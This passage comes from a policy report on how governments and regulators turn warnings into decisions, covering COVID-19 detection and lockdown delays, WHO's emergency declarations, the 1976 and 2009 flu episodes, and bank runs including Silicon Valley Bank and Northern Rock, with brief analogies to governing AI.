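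*Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that contaminated ingredients delayed testing in several European countries as well as in the United States. But 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could already test by 29 January, six days before the United States authorized its first test. American hospital laboratories were allowed to begin testing 22 days after Korean ones. If infections were doubling every three days, as in Europe, they doubled seven times in those 22 days, a more than hundredfold increase.

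The American delay did not lead to better tests. The health department's inspector general later examined 237 developers who had sought authorization by the end of May 2020. *FDA’s authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020*, a summary of the findings in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA received a record number of submissions, often of low quality and from developers who did not know its process. South Korea also approved tests without clinical trials, but it checked the products and the laboratories before testing began.

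### What the Seattle Flu Study found

The American test shortage and the travel rule hid an outbreak around Seattle, and a research project on influenza, the Seattle Flu Study, exposed it. The study had started in autumn 2018 to improve the detection of epidemics. *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics* describes how it collected nasal swabs from hospitals, from kiosks in busy places and from people who swabbed themselves at home and posted the sample, then tested them for up to 26 pathogens. The state health department took its coronavirus samples according to the CDC's criteria, but the flu study enrolled people because they were ill, regardless of where they had travelled, so it could find patients whom the official criteria excluded.

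The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the physician Helen Chu and her team had spent weeks asking federal and state officials for permission to test swabs from their flu study for the new virus. Their research laboratory lacked the certification needed to report results to patients, and the participants had agreed only to a study of flu. On 25 February the team started testing without approval, and it soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled recently.

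Sequencing helped researchers interpret such a case. A virus picks up small copying errors as it spreads, and these are passed on to people infected later in the same chain. Researchers can compare genomes to tell whether cases arrived separately or belong to one local outbreak, and roughly how long that outbreak has been going on. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* reports that researchers sequenced the first community case on 29 February and immediately shared the result with health agencies. Local authorities quickly introduced distancing measures, and officials changed the testing criteria to emphasize people with no travel history.

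The certification and consent rules that blocked the study serve a good purpose, which is to protect patients from unreliable results and from tests they never agreed to. Taiwan used the same idea when it searched through old flu cases, but its disease control agency ran the search itself and had the insurer's records. It found the hidden case in three days. American officials could have decided before the outbreak how a research laboratory may report a dangerous finding in an emergency, but they didn't take up the question until the virus was already spreading.

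### What separated fast detection from slow

General preparedness scores did not predict which countries would do well. The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of readiness for epidemics. South Korea's advantage was narrower and more practical. It had manufacturers, a way of checking laboratories, and an approval procedure it had already used once. These preparations shortened the response, but someone still had to decide to begin it. Park and colleagues warn that the response would have been slower if the pathogen had been completely unfamiliar or the country had relied on imported tests. They also reject a fixed number of cases as the signal to expand testing, because the right moment depends on the disease. For mpox, which spreads mainly through close contact, South Korea kept testing in government laboratories.

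Fast detection also required measurements that officials in Wuhan could not withhold. The Independent Panel's *Second report on progress* (2021) notes that a growing majority of outbreak alerts reach WHO through news or social media. Border checks are more dependable than leaks because they can be repeated every day and do not rely on luck. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the virus in a traveller from Wuhan, two days after the Wuhan health commission had said it knew of no new infections since 3 January. Outsiders would face the same problem with AI if only the company that built a system could measure what it can do, because the company could withhold the results.

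Someone must also have a duty to act on what surveillance finds. On 31 December, Taiwan's disease control agency read news of the outbreak, questioned WHO and sent staff onto flights from Wuhan. Five weeks later, most governments had far better information than Taiwan had that day. On 4 February, WHO's head told them of 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries. The Panel believes they could still have curtailed the epidemic at that point. Many took no concerted action until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month".

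## From warning to decision: declarations and lockdowns in early 2020

Between the end of January and the middle of March 2020, most governments knew that a dangerous virus was spreading and did little to stop it. WHO had given them the strongest warning it could, but few had decided in advance how they would respond to such a warning, so they had to work out a response while infections doubled every few days.

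### What WHO's alarm required

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, let WHO's Director-General declare a public health emergency of international concern. The treaty defines this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Before deciding, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts for advice. In 2020 the treaty had only this one level of alarm, so the committee could advise either for or against a declaration.

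Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, convened the committee on 22 January. Its members split almost evenly, and he asked them to meet again the next day. On 23 January, the day the Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan, they still disagreed. Opponents of a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad, and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. In its statement, the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros held off on a declaration, calling the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one. Under the treaty, however, the test is only whether other countries are at risk, and travellers had already carried the virus to several. The Independent Panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

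On 30 January nearly all the members of the WHO's Emergency Committee favoured declaring an international emergency, and Tedros, the director-general, declared one that day. Confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to 7,818 in a week. Part of the increase came from Chinese laboratories working through a backlog of untested patients, so the virus had spread more slowly than the case count rose. More importantly, it had passed between people in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States.

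The declaration obliged governments to do very little. Their duties to report outbreaks and maintain surveillance applied with or without it. It allowed WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which the treaty defines as non-binding advice. WHO advised countries to look for cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts, and advised against restricting travel and trade. A country that significantly restricted travel anyway had to give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but a country that did too little at home did not have to justify itself. Chatham House, which studied past crises for lessons on governing AI, notes that WHO had no means of enforcement and that countries chose their own responses, from voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantines in China.

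In February many governments screened travellers, issued advice and waited to see what would happen. Some ignored WHO's advice on travel. The United States, for example, barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, but it could barely test for the virus at home.

On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning in the treaty, and he said that using it did not change WHO's assessment or what countries should do. He also criticised "alarming levels of inaction". Spain and France ordered people to stay at home within a week, but Italy's hospitals were overflowing by then, so it is hard to tell how much the word contributed. There is direct evidence that it mattered in Britain. BBC News (2025) quotes the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "did not wish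 the UK to be the first country to abandon containment". Whitty thought it best to wait until WHO had accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread in the UK.

### Britain from January to 23 March

England's deputy chief medical officer was tracking the outbreak by 3 January, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that advises the UK government in a crisis, first met about the outbreak on 22 January. Its advice went to COBR, the government's crisis coordination committee. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of the Inquiry's report on decision-making, notes that SAGE gives a consensus view and does not make policy.

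Some scientists were already much more alarmed than that consensus suggested. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, concluded early on that about half the population could be infected within a year or so, at least doubling the death rate and overwhelming the health system. According to NHS Providers' summary of his evidence to the Inquiry, two other prominent scientists, Jeremy Farrar and Neil Ferguson, agreed with him and said they had discussed it with Whitty and with Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Woolhouse told the Inquiry that the minutes of SAGE and its subcommittees did not convey how serious and urgent the situation was.

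On 11 February, SAGE estimated with low confidence that a British epidemic might peak two to three months after transmission became widespread, according to minutes published by the UK government. Hospitals fill up well before an epidemic of this size peaks, and with so little testing nobody could say whether widespread transmission had already begun, so readers of the minutes could easily have overestimated how long they had to prepare.

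Ministers heard how bad the outbreak could get. *COVID*, an analysis of Britain's preparations, describes their "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which up to 80% of the population would be infected, only half of them with symptoms. According to the Inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in full in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), ministers and officials understood the scenario but not that it was becoming more likely. The label may have contributed to this, because a worst case sounds improbable and the 80% figure stayed the same while the chance of reaching it rose. Ministers also believed that the country was well prepared, because the Cabinet Office and the health department had told them so.

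During the school half-term holiday, the Cabinet did not meet between 14 and 25 February, and COBR did not meet between 19 and 26 February. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was staying at a country house, and the Inquiry found no sign of any significant briefing on the virus, according to passages quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025). At the growth rate SAGE later estimated, infections multiply about seven- to thirteenfold in the 11 days without a Cabinet meeting. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied on London to lead. In Edinburgh and Belfast, ministers were still discussing the virus under "any other business" in late February. Johnson first chaired COBR on 2 March. The Inquiry found that the threat should have been clear by the end of January and, like the Independent Panel, called February "a lost month".

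On 3 March the government published an action plan based on its strategy for pandemic influenza. Officials would first contain the virus by tracing contacts and isolating the infected, and then delay its spread with measures such as social distancing. The influenza strategy assumed that a government could slow a pandemic but not stop it, so most people would eventually catch the virus. The Inquiry rejects the claim that ministers wanted people infected sooner. Ministers regarded population immunity as the eventual result of a wave they believed they could not prevent.

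This assumption also affected the timing. SAGE advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak, partly to limit their social and economic cost. Whitty and Vallance also feared that the public would not follow the rules for long, an idea known as behavioural fatigue. If people will stay at home for only 12 weeks, it makes sense to save those weeks for when they prevent the most infections. The Inquiry found that the idea had no basis in behavioural science. Robert West, who sat on the government's behavioural advisory group, had publicly rejected it in 2020 (Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*). Compliance during the first lockdown was high. Even if the public had been certain to tire of the rules, the plan required officials to know how far away the peak was. They had 39 confirmed cases when the action plan came out, and soon stopped testing in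 the community because they lacked capacity.

Containment had failed by 12 March. On 13 March SAGE concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought, perhaps thousands of new ones a day. Modelling indicated that the health service would be overwhelmed even with isolation and distancing. A Downing Street official sitting in on the scientists' discussion wrote in his notebook, "WE ARE NOT READY". The next day, a whiteboard in the prime minister's office showed a projection of more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors.

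The government advised people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March and closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March. On 22 March Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Johnson that Londoners found the advice unclear or were ignoring it. By 23 March almost 300 people had died, cases were doubling every three to four days, and London's intensive care units were within ten days of filling up. That evening, ten days after SAGE changed its mind, Johnson ordered the country to stay at home.

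Part of the reason for those ten days is that Britain had no plan for a lockdown. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called it "remarkable" that none of the four governments had planned for one. A special report by Grey and MacAskill in April 2020 found that Johnson's scientific committees had not studied a strict lockdown until mid-March. One exception was a paper of 9 March, apparently written by Steven Riley of Imperial College London for the government's modelling advisers. It called for intense control measures such as lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

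### Disputes over the Inquiry's report

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020, accused the Inquiry of rewriting history by playing down the experts' mistakes. He said that scientists had been wrong on most of the big questions, had advised against serious restrictions, and had expected the country to reach herd immunity by September. He had declined the Inquiry's offer to respond before publication.

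The UK Covid-19 Inquiry supports some of this. It criticizes Whitty's delay and the belief in behavioural fatigue, but it disagrees with Cummings about the cause. It describes SAGE's advice as high-quality but limited, partly because ministers didn't state clear objectives. Scientists can't say whether a lockdown is worthwhile unless ministers tell them how many deaths they would accept to avoid one. But unclear objectives don't excuse factual errors, such as underestimating how widely the virus had spread.

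Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, dispute the estimate of lives lost to delay and also object that the Inquiry's report blames mistaken assumptions without exploring why everyone accepted them. Part of the reason is that several of the assumptions came from the influenza plan, which officials already trusted.

Before the report came out, the Government Office for Science raised a different objection. It told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the later stages of the pandemic held more useful lessons than the first weeks, because scientific advice had improved as data accumulated. But better data did not make the governments decide faster in autumn 2020. They had mass testing by then, and many people had predicted the second wave, yet they were still late. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it did not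 impose a two-week lockdown until 23 October. In England, the Inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began on 5 November.

It is also easy to judge these decisions harshly in hindsight. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) quotes Hallett's acknowledgement that there was often "no right answer or good outcome". She mainly criticises the governments for delaying decisions until their better options were gone. Her 19 recommendations include reforming each government's structures for making decisions in an emergency. Keir Starmer's government published its formal response in March 2026 and said it was acting on her work.

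### Taiwan's command centre

Vallance told the Inquiry that an emergency requires a system that "swings into action immediately" and a structure that stays constant. Britain had neither, and the government created new ministerial groups in mid-March 2020, then replaced them two months later. Hallett reports that Vallance thought it was less clear how scientific advice reached the March groups.

Taiwan's Communicable Disease Control Act already allowed the health ministry, with the cabinet's consent, to set up a Central Epidemic Command Center, in which a single commander coordinates the ministries, local governments and other bodies involved. Officials had used such centers before, including for influenza in 2009 and 2013. They activated one on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case and ten days before WHO's declaration.

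The centre has three levels and opened at the lowest, under the head of the disease control agency. On 23 January, as WHO's experts disagreed for a second day, Taiwan moved it up a level and put the health minister in charge. It reached the highest level on 27 February. By then the government had banned exports of surgical masks, started rationing them, and postponed the new school term by two weeks.

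If the outbreak had died out in January, opening the centre at its lowest level would have wasted little more than some officials' time. Taiwanese officials therefore needed less evidence for their first step than WHO's experts thought they needed for theirs, and could escalate as the evidence grew. Under this system, one person also had the job of deciding what to do next. In Britain in February, responsibility was shared between a prime minister who was not attending the meetings and a health secretary who had to persuade other departments.

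We can't tell how much of Taiwan's success was due to the centre, since the country also had strict border controls and a public that remembered SARS. On 25 February Taiwan's legislature passed a special act that let the centre's commander take whatever measures were "necessary" to control the disease. Legal scholars in Taiwan criticized the wording as far too vague.

### The false alarms of 1976 and 2009

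People who hesitated in 2020 could remember earlier warnings about threats that turned out to be minor. In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

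Vaccination began on 1 October. Over the next ten weeks about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine. Doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and the virus never caused an outbreak beyond Fort Dix. Investigators later counted 532 cases of the syndrome among people who had recently been vaccinated, and estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all.

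The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the US health secretary in 1978. They reported that the experts involved had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Ordering the vaccine was reasonable at those odds. Manufacturers needed months to make it, so a delay would have done great harm in a real pandemic, while unused doses would have wasted only money.

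Giving people the vaccine was a separate decision from making it, and a false alarm would do a different kind of harm, because vaccination exposed healthy people to a small risk. By October, eight months had passed without another outbreak, which made a pandemic less likely. An adviser had raised the possibility of storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could spread across the country before doctors had given enough injections. That was a serious argument, but it weakened with each month that passed without an outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for tying the two decisions together and for not preparing to reconsider as evidence came in.

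The CDC's director lost his job in 1977. The episode made American officials warier of mass vaccination, but they also learned from it to proceed in stages. When a new H1N1 influenza virus, also called swine flu, appeared in 2009, the US government ordered vaccine in the spring and stressed that it would decide later whether to use the vaccine.

WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern on 25 April 2009, over H1N1 swine flu. On 11 June it moved to the highest phase of a separate six-phase pandemic scale. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and most patients recovered without treatment. Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO announced a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

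Members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. In 2010 an investigation in the medical journal BMJ found that experts who had helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic influenza had taken money from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee secret, so outsiders could not check the members' interests. Fineberg, who by then was leading a review of WHO's response, reported in 2011 that he and his colleagues had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but they criticized the secrecy and the lack of a measure of severity.

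Calling the 2009 pandemic a false alarm also understates the harm. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. Many of those who died were young, and many lived in countries that could not test widely. WHO was right that a pandemic was under way, but many governments had prepared for a much deadlier one.

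The gap between forecast and outcome was especially large in Britain, where projections in 2009 had reached 65,000 deaths and fewer than 500 people died. According to book extracts that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, Whitty was in government at the time, and in early 2020 there was tension between him and Vallance over whether to wait or act. The Inquiry also attributes Johnson's slowness partly to scepticism left by earlier outbreaks. In France, where politicians had mocked the health minister for overspending in 2009, the state's reserve of surgical masks shrank from about a billion to 117 million by early 2020, although changes in stockpiling policy also played a part. WHO waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, almost five months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. It's hard to prove that criticism of the 2009 response caused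 that delay, but it gave officials a reason to fear acting too early.

### The amended Regulations

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a level called a pandemic emergency, above the existing emergency of international concern. The Director-General can declare one for an infectious disease that meets all of these conditions:

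- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" are the most useful part, because they let WHO declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. The change also gives governments a legal definition, which they did not have when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in a March 2020 speech. But it does not add the level below a full emergency that the divided committee had asked for on 23 January 2020. Negotiators discussed such an early-action alert and dropped it. A committee faced with a few hundred cases and uncertain evidence would again have to choose between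 an emergency and nothing. The new top level could even encourage delay, if governments come to treat the older declaration as a sign that the situation is not yet serious.

The amendments require each country to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the treaty, and set up a committee of member states to help with implementation. The committee cannot punish anyone, and WHO's recommendations are still only advice. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it. The separate Pandemic Agreement, adopted by member states in 2025, states that it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. According to Chatham House, the agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines and financing preparedness is either missing or non-binding. After WHO declares a pandemic emergency, each government must still decide what to close and when, unless its own laws or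 plans already tie those steps to the declaration.

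## Legal powers prepared before a bank run

Banking law settles more emergency powers in advance than public health law does. In March 2023, American officials closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on a Friday morning, and by Sunday evening they had used a power Congress created in 1991 to guarantee all its deposits. But the day before the closure, SVB had failed to get an emergency loan from the central bank, partly because nobody could move the collateral in time.

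### Why depositors run

In a small example of Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, a hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank, which invests the whole $10,000 in a project. The project earns 50% if the bank leaves it alone for two years, but returns only the original sum if the bank cashes it in after one. The depositors don't know when they will need their money, so the bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides what is left after two years among those who wait.

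In an ordinary year, 20 people need their money early. The bank cashes in $2,200 to pay them, the remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, and each of the other 80 people gets about $146. Waiting pays more than withdrawing early, so people who don't need their money early leave it in the bank.

Now suppose each depositor expects all the others to withdraw after a year. The bank owes $11,000 and has only $10,000. It can pay 90 people in full and one in part, and the last nine in the queue get nothing. Anyone who waits for the second year also gets nothing, so withdrawing is the sensible choice, even for a depositor who knows the project is sound. If more than 73 people withdraw, those who wait get less than $110. That threshold falls to 42 if the bank has to sell its investments at a 20% discount to raise cash quickly.

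A guarantee works by changing what people get for waiting. If the government promises everyone who waits at least $120, whatever the others do, only the 20 who need the money early have a reason to withdraw it. The project then finishes, the bank pays each person who waited $146, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig also considered a rule that the bank stops paying after the twentieth withdrawal, which resembles the automatic halts on stock exchanges. That rule works only if the bank knows how many people need their money early.

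The guarantee is free to the government only if the bank's investments are good. If they have lost money, the government has to cover the shortfall. During a real run, officials may have a day or less to work out whether the bank's investments are good.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 13 March 2023

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let SVB keep most of them on its books at cost because it intended to hold them until they matured. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) puts the hidden loss at $15.1 billion at the end of 2022, when the shareholders' stake in the company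 was about $16 billion.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor and takes over failed banks. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. The ten largest depositors had an average of $1.3 billion each, so a few depositors could withdraw billions of dollars.

Most of the clock times below come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office. All are Eastern time.

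| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, evening | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
| Thursday 9 March | Customers try to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits |
| Thursday, 7:00 pm | The Federal Reserve's transfer system closes before SVB's collateral gets through |
| Friday 10 March, 11:15 am | California's regulator closes SVB and puts the FDIC in charge |
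| Saturday 11 March | FDIC and Federal Reserve staff start preparing the case for a full guarantee |
| Saturday, 8:15 pm | The FDIC begins looking for a buyer |
| Sunday 12 March, 1:30 pm | The Federal Reserve Board meets to approve the guarantee |
| Sunday, 5:00–5:20 pm | The FDIC's board approves it |
| Sunday, 5:56 pm | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gives the final approval |
| Sunday, 6:15 pm | The agencies announce the guarantee and a new lending facility |
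| Monday 13 March | SVB's customers regain access to all their money |

Depositors took Wednesday's announcement, which was meant to reassure people, as a sign of distress. Venture capital firms told the companies they had invested in to move their money, and founders spread the news in group chats. By Thursday evening, SVB was warning its supervisors to expect more than $100 billion in further withdrawals on Friday. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that would have removed nearly nine-tenths of the bank's deposits.

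Fortune (2023), citing the California regulator's order, reports that SVB ended Thursday with a cash balance of minus $958 million. SVB could not cover the usual list of cheques and other payments that the Federal Reserve sent it to settle.

### The loan that missed the deadline

Central banks lend to banks that are short of cash but have good assets, and take those assets as collateral. The Federal Reserve does this through its discount window. SVB had plenty of bonds to offer on Thursday, but most of them were not held where the Fed could lend against them.

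Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a government-sponsored lender, for $20 billion. At the end of 2022, SVB had spare collateral there worth $25.9 billion. But the home loan bank raises money by selling bonds, and it was too late in the business day to sell enough of them. The Federal Reserve can create the money it lends, but SVB had pledged only $5.3 billion of collateral to it. SVB then asked the home loan bank to transfer $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve, but staff could not finish the necessary recalculations that day.

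SVB then asked BNY Mellon, which held its government securities, to send $20 billion of them to the Federal Reserve. BNY Mellon's deadline had passed, but the bank agreed to extend it. The Federal Reserve wanted a test trade first. There was no time for one before its transfer system closed at 7:00 pm, and the Federal Reserve declined to keep the system open. Its Board in Washington had reportedly learned of the run only at 3:00 pm.

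The securities arrived on Friday morning. The $20 billion would have covered Thursday night's overdraft about twenty times over, but by Friday morning it was a fifth of what customers were expected to withdraw.

These details are less certain than the times of the votes. Scott and Kortje take them largely from the Wall Street Journal, because the Federal Reserve's review (2023) stops at 8 March. They ask the Federal Reserve to publish a full account of the final hours.

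Scott and Kortje also argue that SVB was solvent and that a large enough loan might therefore have saved it. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that SVB was probably already insolvent if its assets were counted at market prices. The two positions are closer than they sound, because by Scott and Kortje's own figures, the loss on the bonds would have left shareholders with less than $1 billion.

The next two banks to fail did get loans. On 10 March the Federal Reserve kept its transfer system open late for Signature Bank in New York, which had lost 20% of its deposits that day. New York's regulator still closed Signature that Sunday. First Republic, in San Francisco, borrowed as much as $109 billion through the discount window. It relied on overnight loans through the end of March (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets, and it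 failed on 1 May. Quicker lending would have given SVB at least another day, but might not have saved it, since First Republic failed even with seven more weeks.

SVB could easily have moved the collateral and run the test trade before the run, though, and it did not test its access to the discount window at all in 2022. Many banks were no better prepared. Cyprus Mail's *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023) reports that just over 40% of eligible institutions had borrowed from the window in 11 years, even counting $1,000 test loans. Some of the others may have completed the paperwork without ever borrowing.

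Bankers avoid the discount window partly because borrowing looks like an admission of trouble. The Richmond Fed quotes William Demchak, head of the large American bank PNC, as saying that using it for anything but a test tells the world "you failed". A bank that feels this way will put off calling until late in the day, when it could miss a cut-off time. Scott and Kortje recommend longer operating hours, instant transfer of collateral, and better coordination between Washington and the regional Federal Reserve banks. Routine tests would also reduce the stigma, because borrowing a little every few months doesn't suggest that a bank is in trouble.

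### Why supervisors had not forced repairs

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB and knew about many of its problems. In November 2021 its examiners told SVB that its plan for raising cash in an emergency was inadequate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank had only partly fixed this when it failed. In August 2022 the supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal, non-public enforcement action that would have held SVB's directors responsible for fixing the problems. They kept it open to add further examination results, and it was still unfinished almost seven months later.

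The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls this approach "too deliberative". Supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus. They had also rated SVB as well managed when it was smaller, and a new team found that judgement hard to overturn. According to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024), a later GAO study pointed to the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating low-level concerns to enforcement.

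The review also blames a 2018 law that loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, and a policy change that put more of the burden of proof on supervisors. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes this and gives more weight to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Rising rates explain why the bonds lost value, but not why supervisors who saw the risk took so long to act.

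Another explanation, given in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), is that examiners behaved like management consultants and paid too little attention to basic financial risks. GAO's figures give this some support. Only 15 of the 68 findings that supervisors issued to SVB from 2018 until its failure concerned liquidity or risk management.

Since 1991, American law has required regulators to take set steps when a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below fixed levels. SVB did not set off this trigger because the hidden loss on its bonds did not count against its capital. Its main capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for large banks. In 2011, GAO warned that capital is a lagging indicator and recommended that regulators consider other triggers as well, but regulators adopted none of the ones they considered.

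Rapid asset growth was one obvious candidate for triggering a compulsory test of emergency borrowing. From 2019 to 2021 SVB's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, while the median for 19 similar banks was 33%. The trigger would have applied to both banks at least a year before they failed. It might also have applied to some healthy banks, but the test would have been a very small burden on them.

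### The weekend decision

The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. This usually leaves uninsured depositors to wait for their money and perhaps lose some of it. Congress allowed one departure from the rule, the systemic risk exception. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out who has to agree:

- at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board
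- at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board
- the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President

The Secretary must determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would avoid or reduce that harm. In March 2023 both boards voted unanimously for the exception.

Officials had fresh data but no time for a long study. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes how supervisors spent the weekend asking banks about withdrawals, cash and borrowing capacity, and learned that large corporate customers were pulling money out of other banks. Several SVB depositors had already missed payroll, and on Friday some companies sold their claims on SVB for 90 cents on the dollar to pay their staff. The statute already specified who would vote, what they had to find and what they could then do, so officials only had to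 decide whether SVB and Signature met the test. Any law granting comparable power over AI companies would have to specify the same things.

The guarantee covered depositors at those two banks. For other banks, the Federal Reserve created the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds. Banks could borrow against the bonds' face value instead of their market price, which was the program's main attraction. SVB's long-term bonds had cost about $91 billion and would have sold for $76 billion, so a bank with a similar portfolio could borrow roughly $15 billion more than it could against market price. Only bonds a bank already owned on 12 March qualified, which stopped banks from buying cheap bonds to borrow against. The Treasury put up $25 billion to cover possible losses, and by 5 April banks had borrowed $79 billion.

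Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and stabilized the week after. GAO concludes that the guarantee probably helped, but it cannot separate the guarantee's effect from that of the lending program, which the agencies announced at the same time. Confidence returned more slowly, and the price of insurance against a regional bank's default kept rising until the end of March.

Unlike the guarantee in the Diamond-Dybvig model, this one cost money, because SVB's assets had lost value. The FDIC puts the cost of covering uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion, which it is recovering through a special charge on 110 other banks.

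### Northern Rock and SVB's British subsidiary

Britain faced a bank run in 2007 without legal powers prepared in advance, and another in 2023 with them. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, depended heavily on short-term borrowing from investors. That market seized up on 9 August 2007, and within days the bank told its regulator that it was in trouble. Officials then had about a month to act, but no legal procedure for taking over a failing bank. A sale needed the shareholders' consent and would have taken weeks in public view. Ordinary insolvency would have frozen customers' accounts.

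On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning customers queued outside its branches. News of the rescue loan had started the run, much as Demchak would have predicted. It made sense to join the queue, because deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000, and claims could take months.

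On 17 September the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised that the government would guarantee all existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared. This fits the model well, since Northern Rock's loans had not changed over the weekend. The government still had to decide what to do with the bank. It looked for a buyer for five months, then rushed a law through Parliament in February 2008 to nationalize the bank. The Banking Act 2009 created a permanent system that lets the Bank of England transfer a failing bank to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank without the shareholders' consent.

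SVB had a British subsidiary, SVB UK, with about £6.7 billion of deposits. On the evening of Friday 10 March 2023, the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, which would have protected customers only up to £85,000 each. Technology companies protested that they would not be able to pay their staff. By early Monday the Bank had used the 2009 Act to sell SVB UK to HSBC for £1, and customers kept all their money at no cost to taxpayers. The Act also lets the Treasury change other laws to make a rescue work, and the Treasury used this power the same day to exempt HSBC from rules that would have hindered the purchase.

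The two cases differed in more than the law. Northern Rock was more than ten times larger than SVB UK, which HSBC could absorb easily, and few banks wanted to take on a mortgage lender in September 2007. But even a willing buyer could not have completed a purchase of Northern Rock in one weekend under the law of 2007.

The attempt to sell the American parent shows that legal powers also need practical preparation. The FDIC also had the power to sell a failed bank over a weekend. When it tried to sell SVB, bids were due less than a day after it began looking for a buyer. It received three bids. Two were invalid because the bidders' boards had not approved them, and none met the least-cost test. SVB had filed its first plan for its own failure only in December 2022, and GAO reports that the plan listed no potential buyers. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023. The FDIC had suspended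 the requirement for such plans from 2018 to 2021, while both banks were growing quickly.

### How other banks survived the runs

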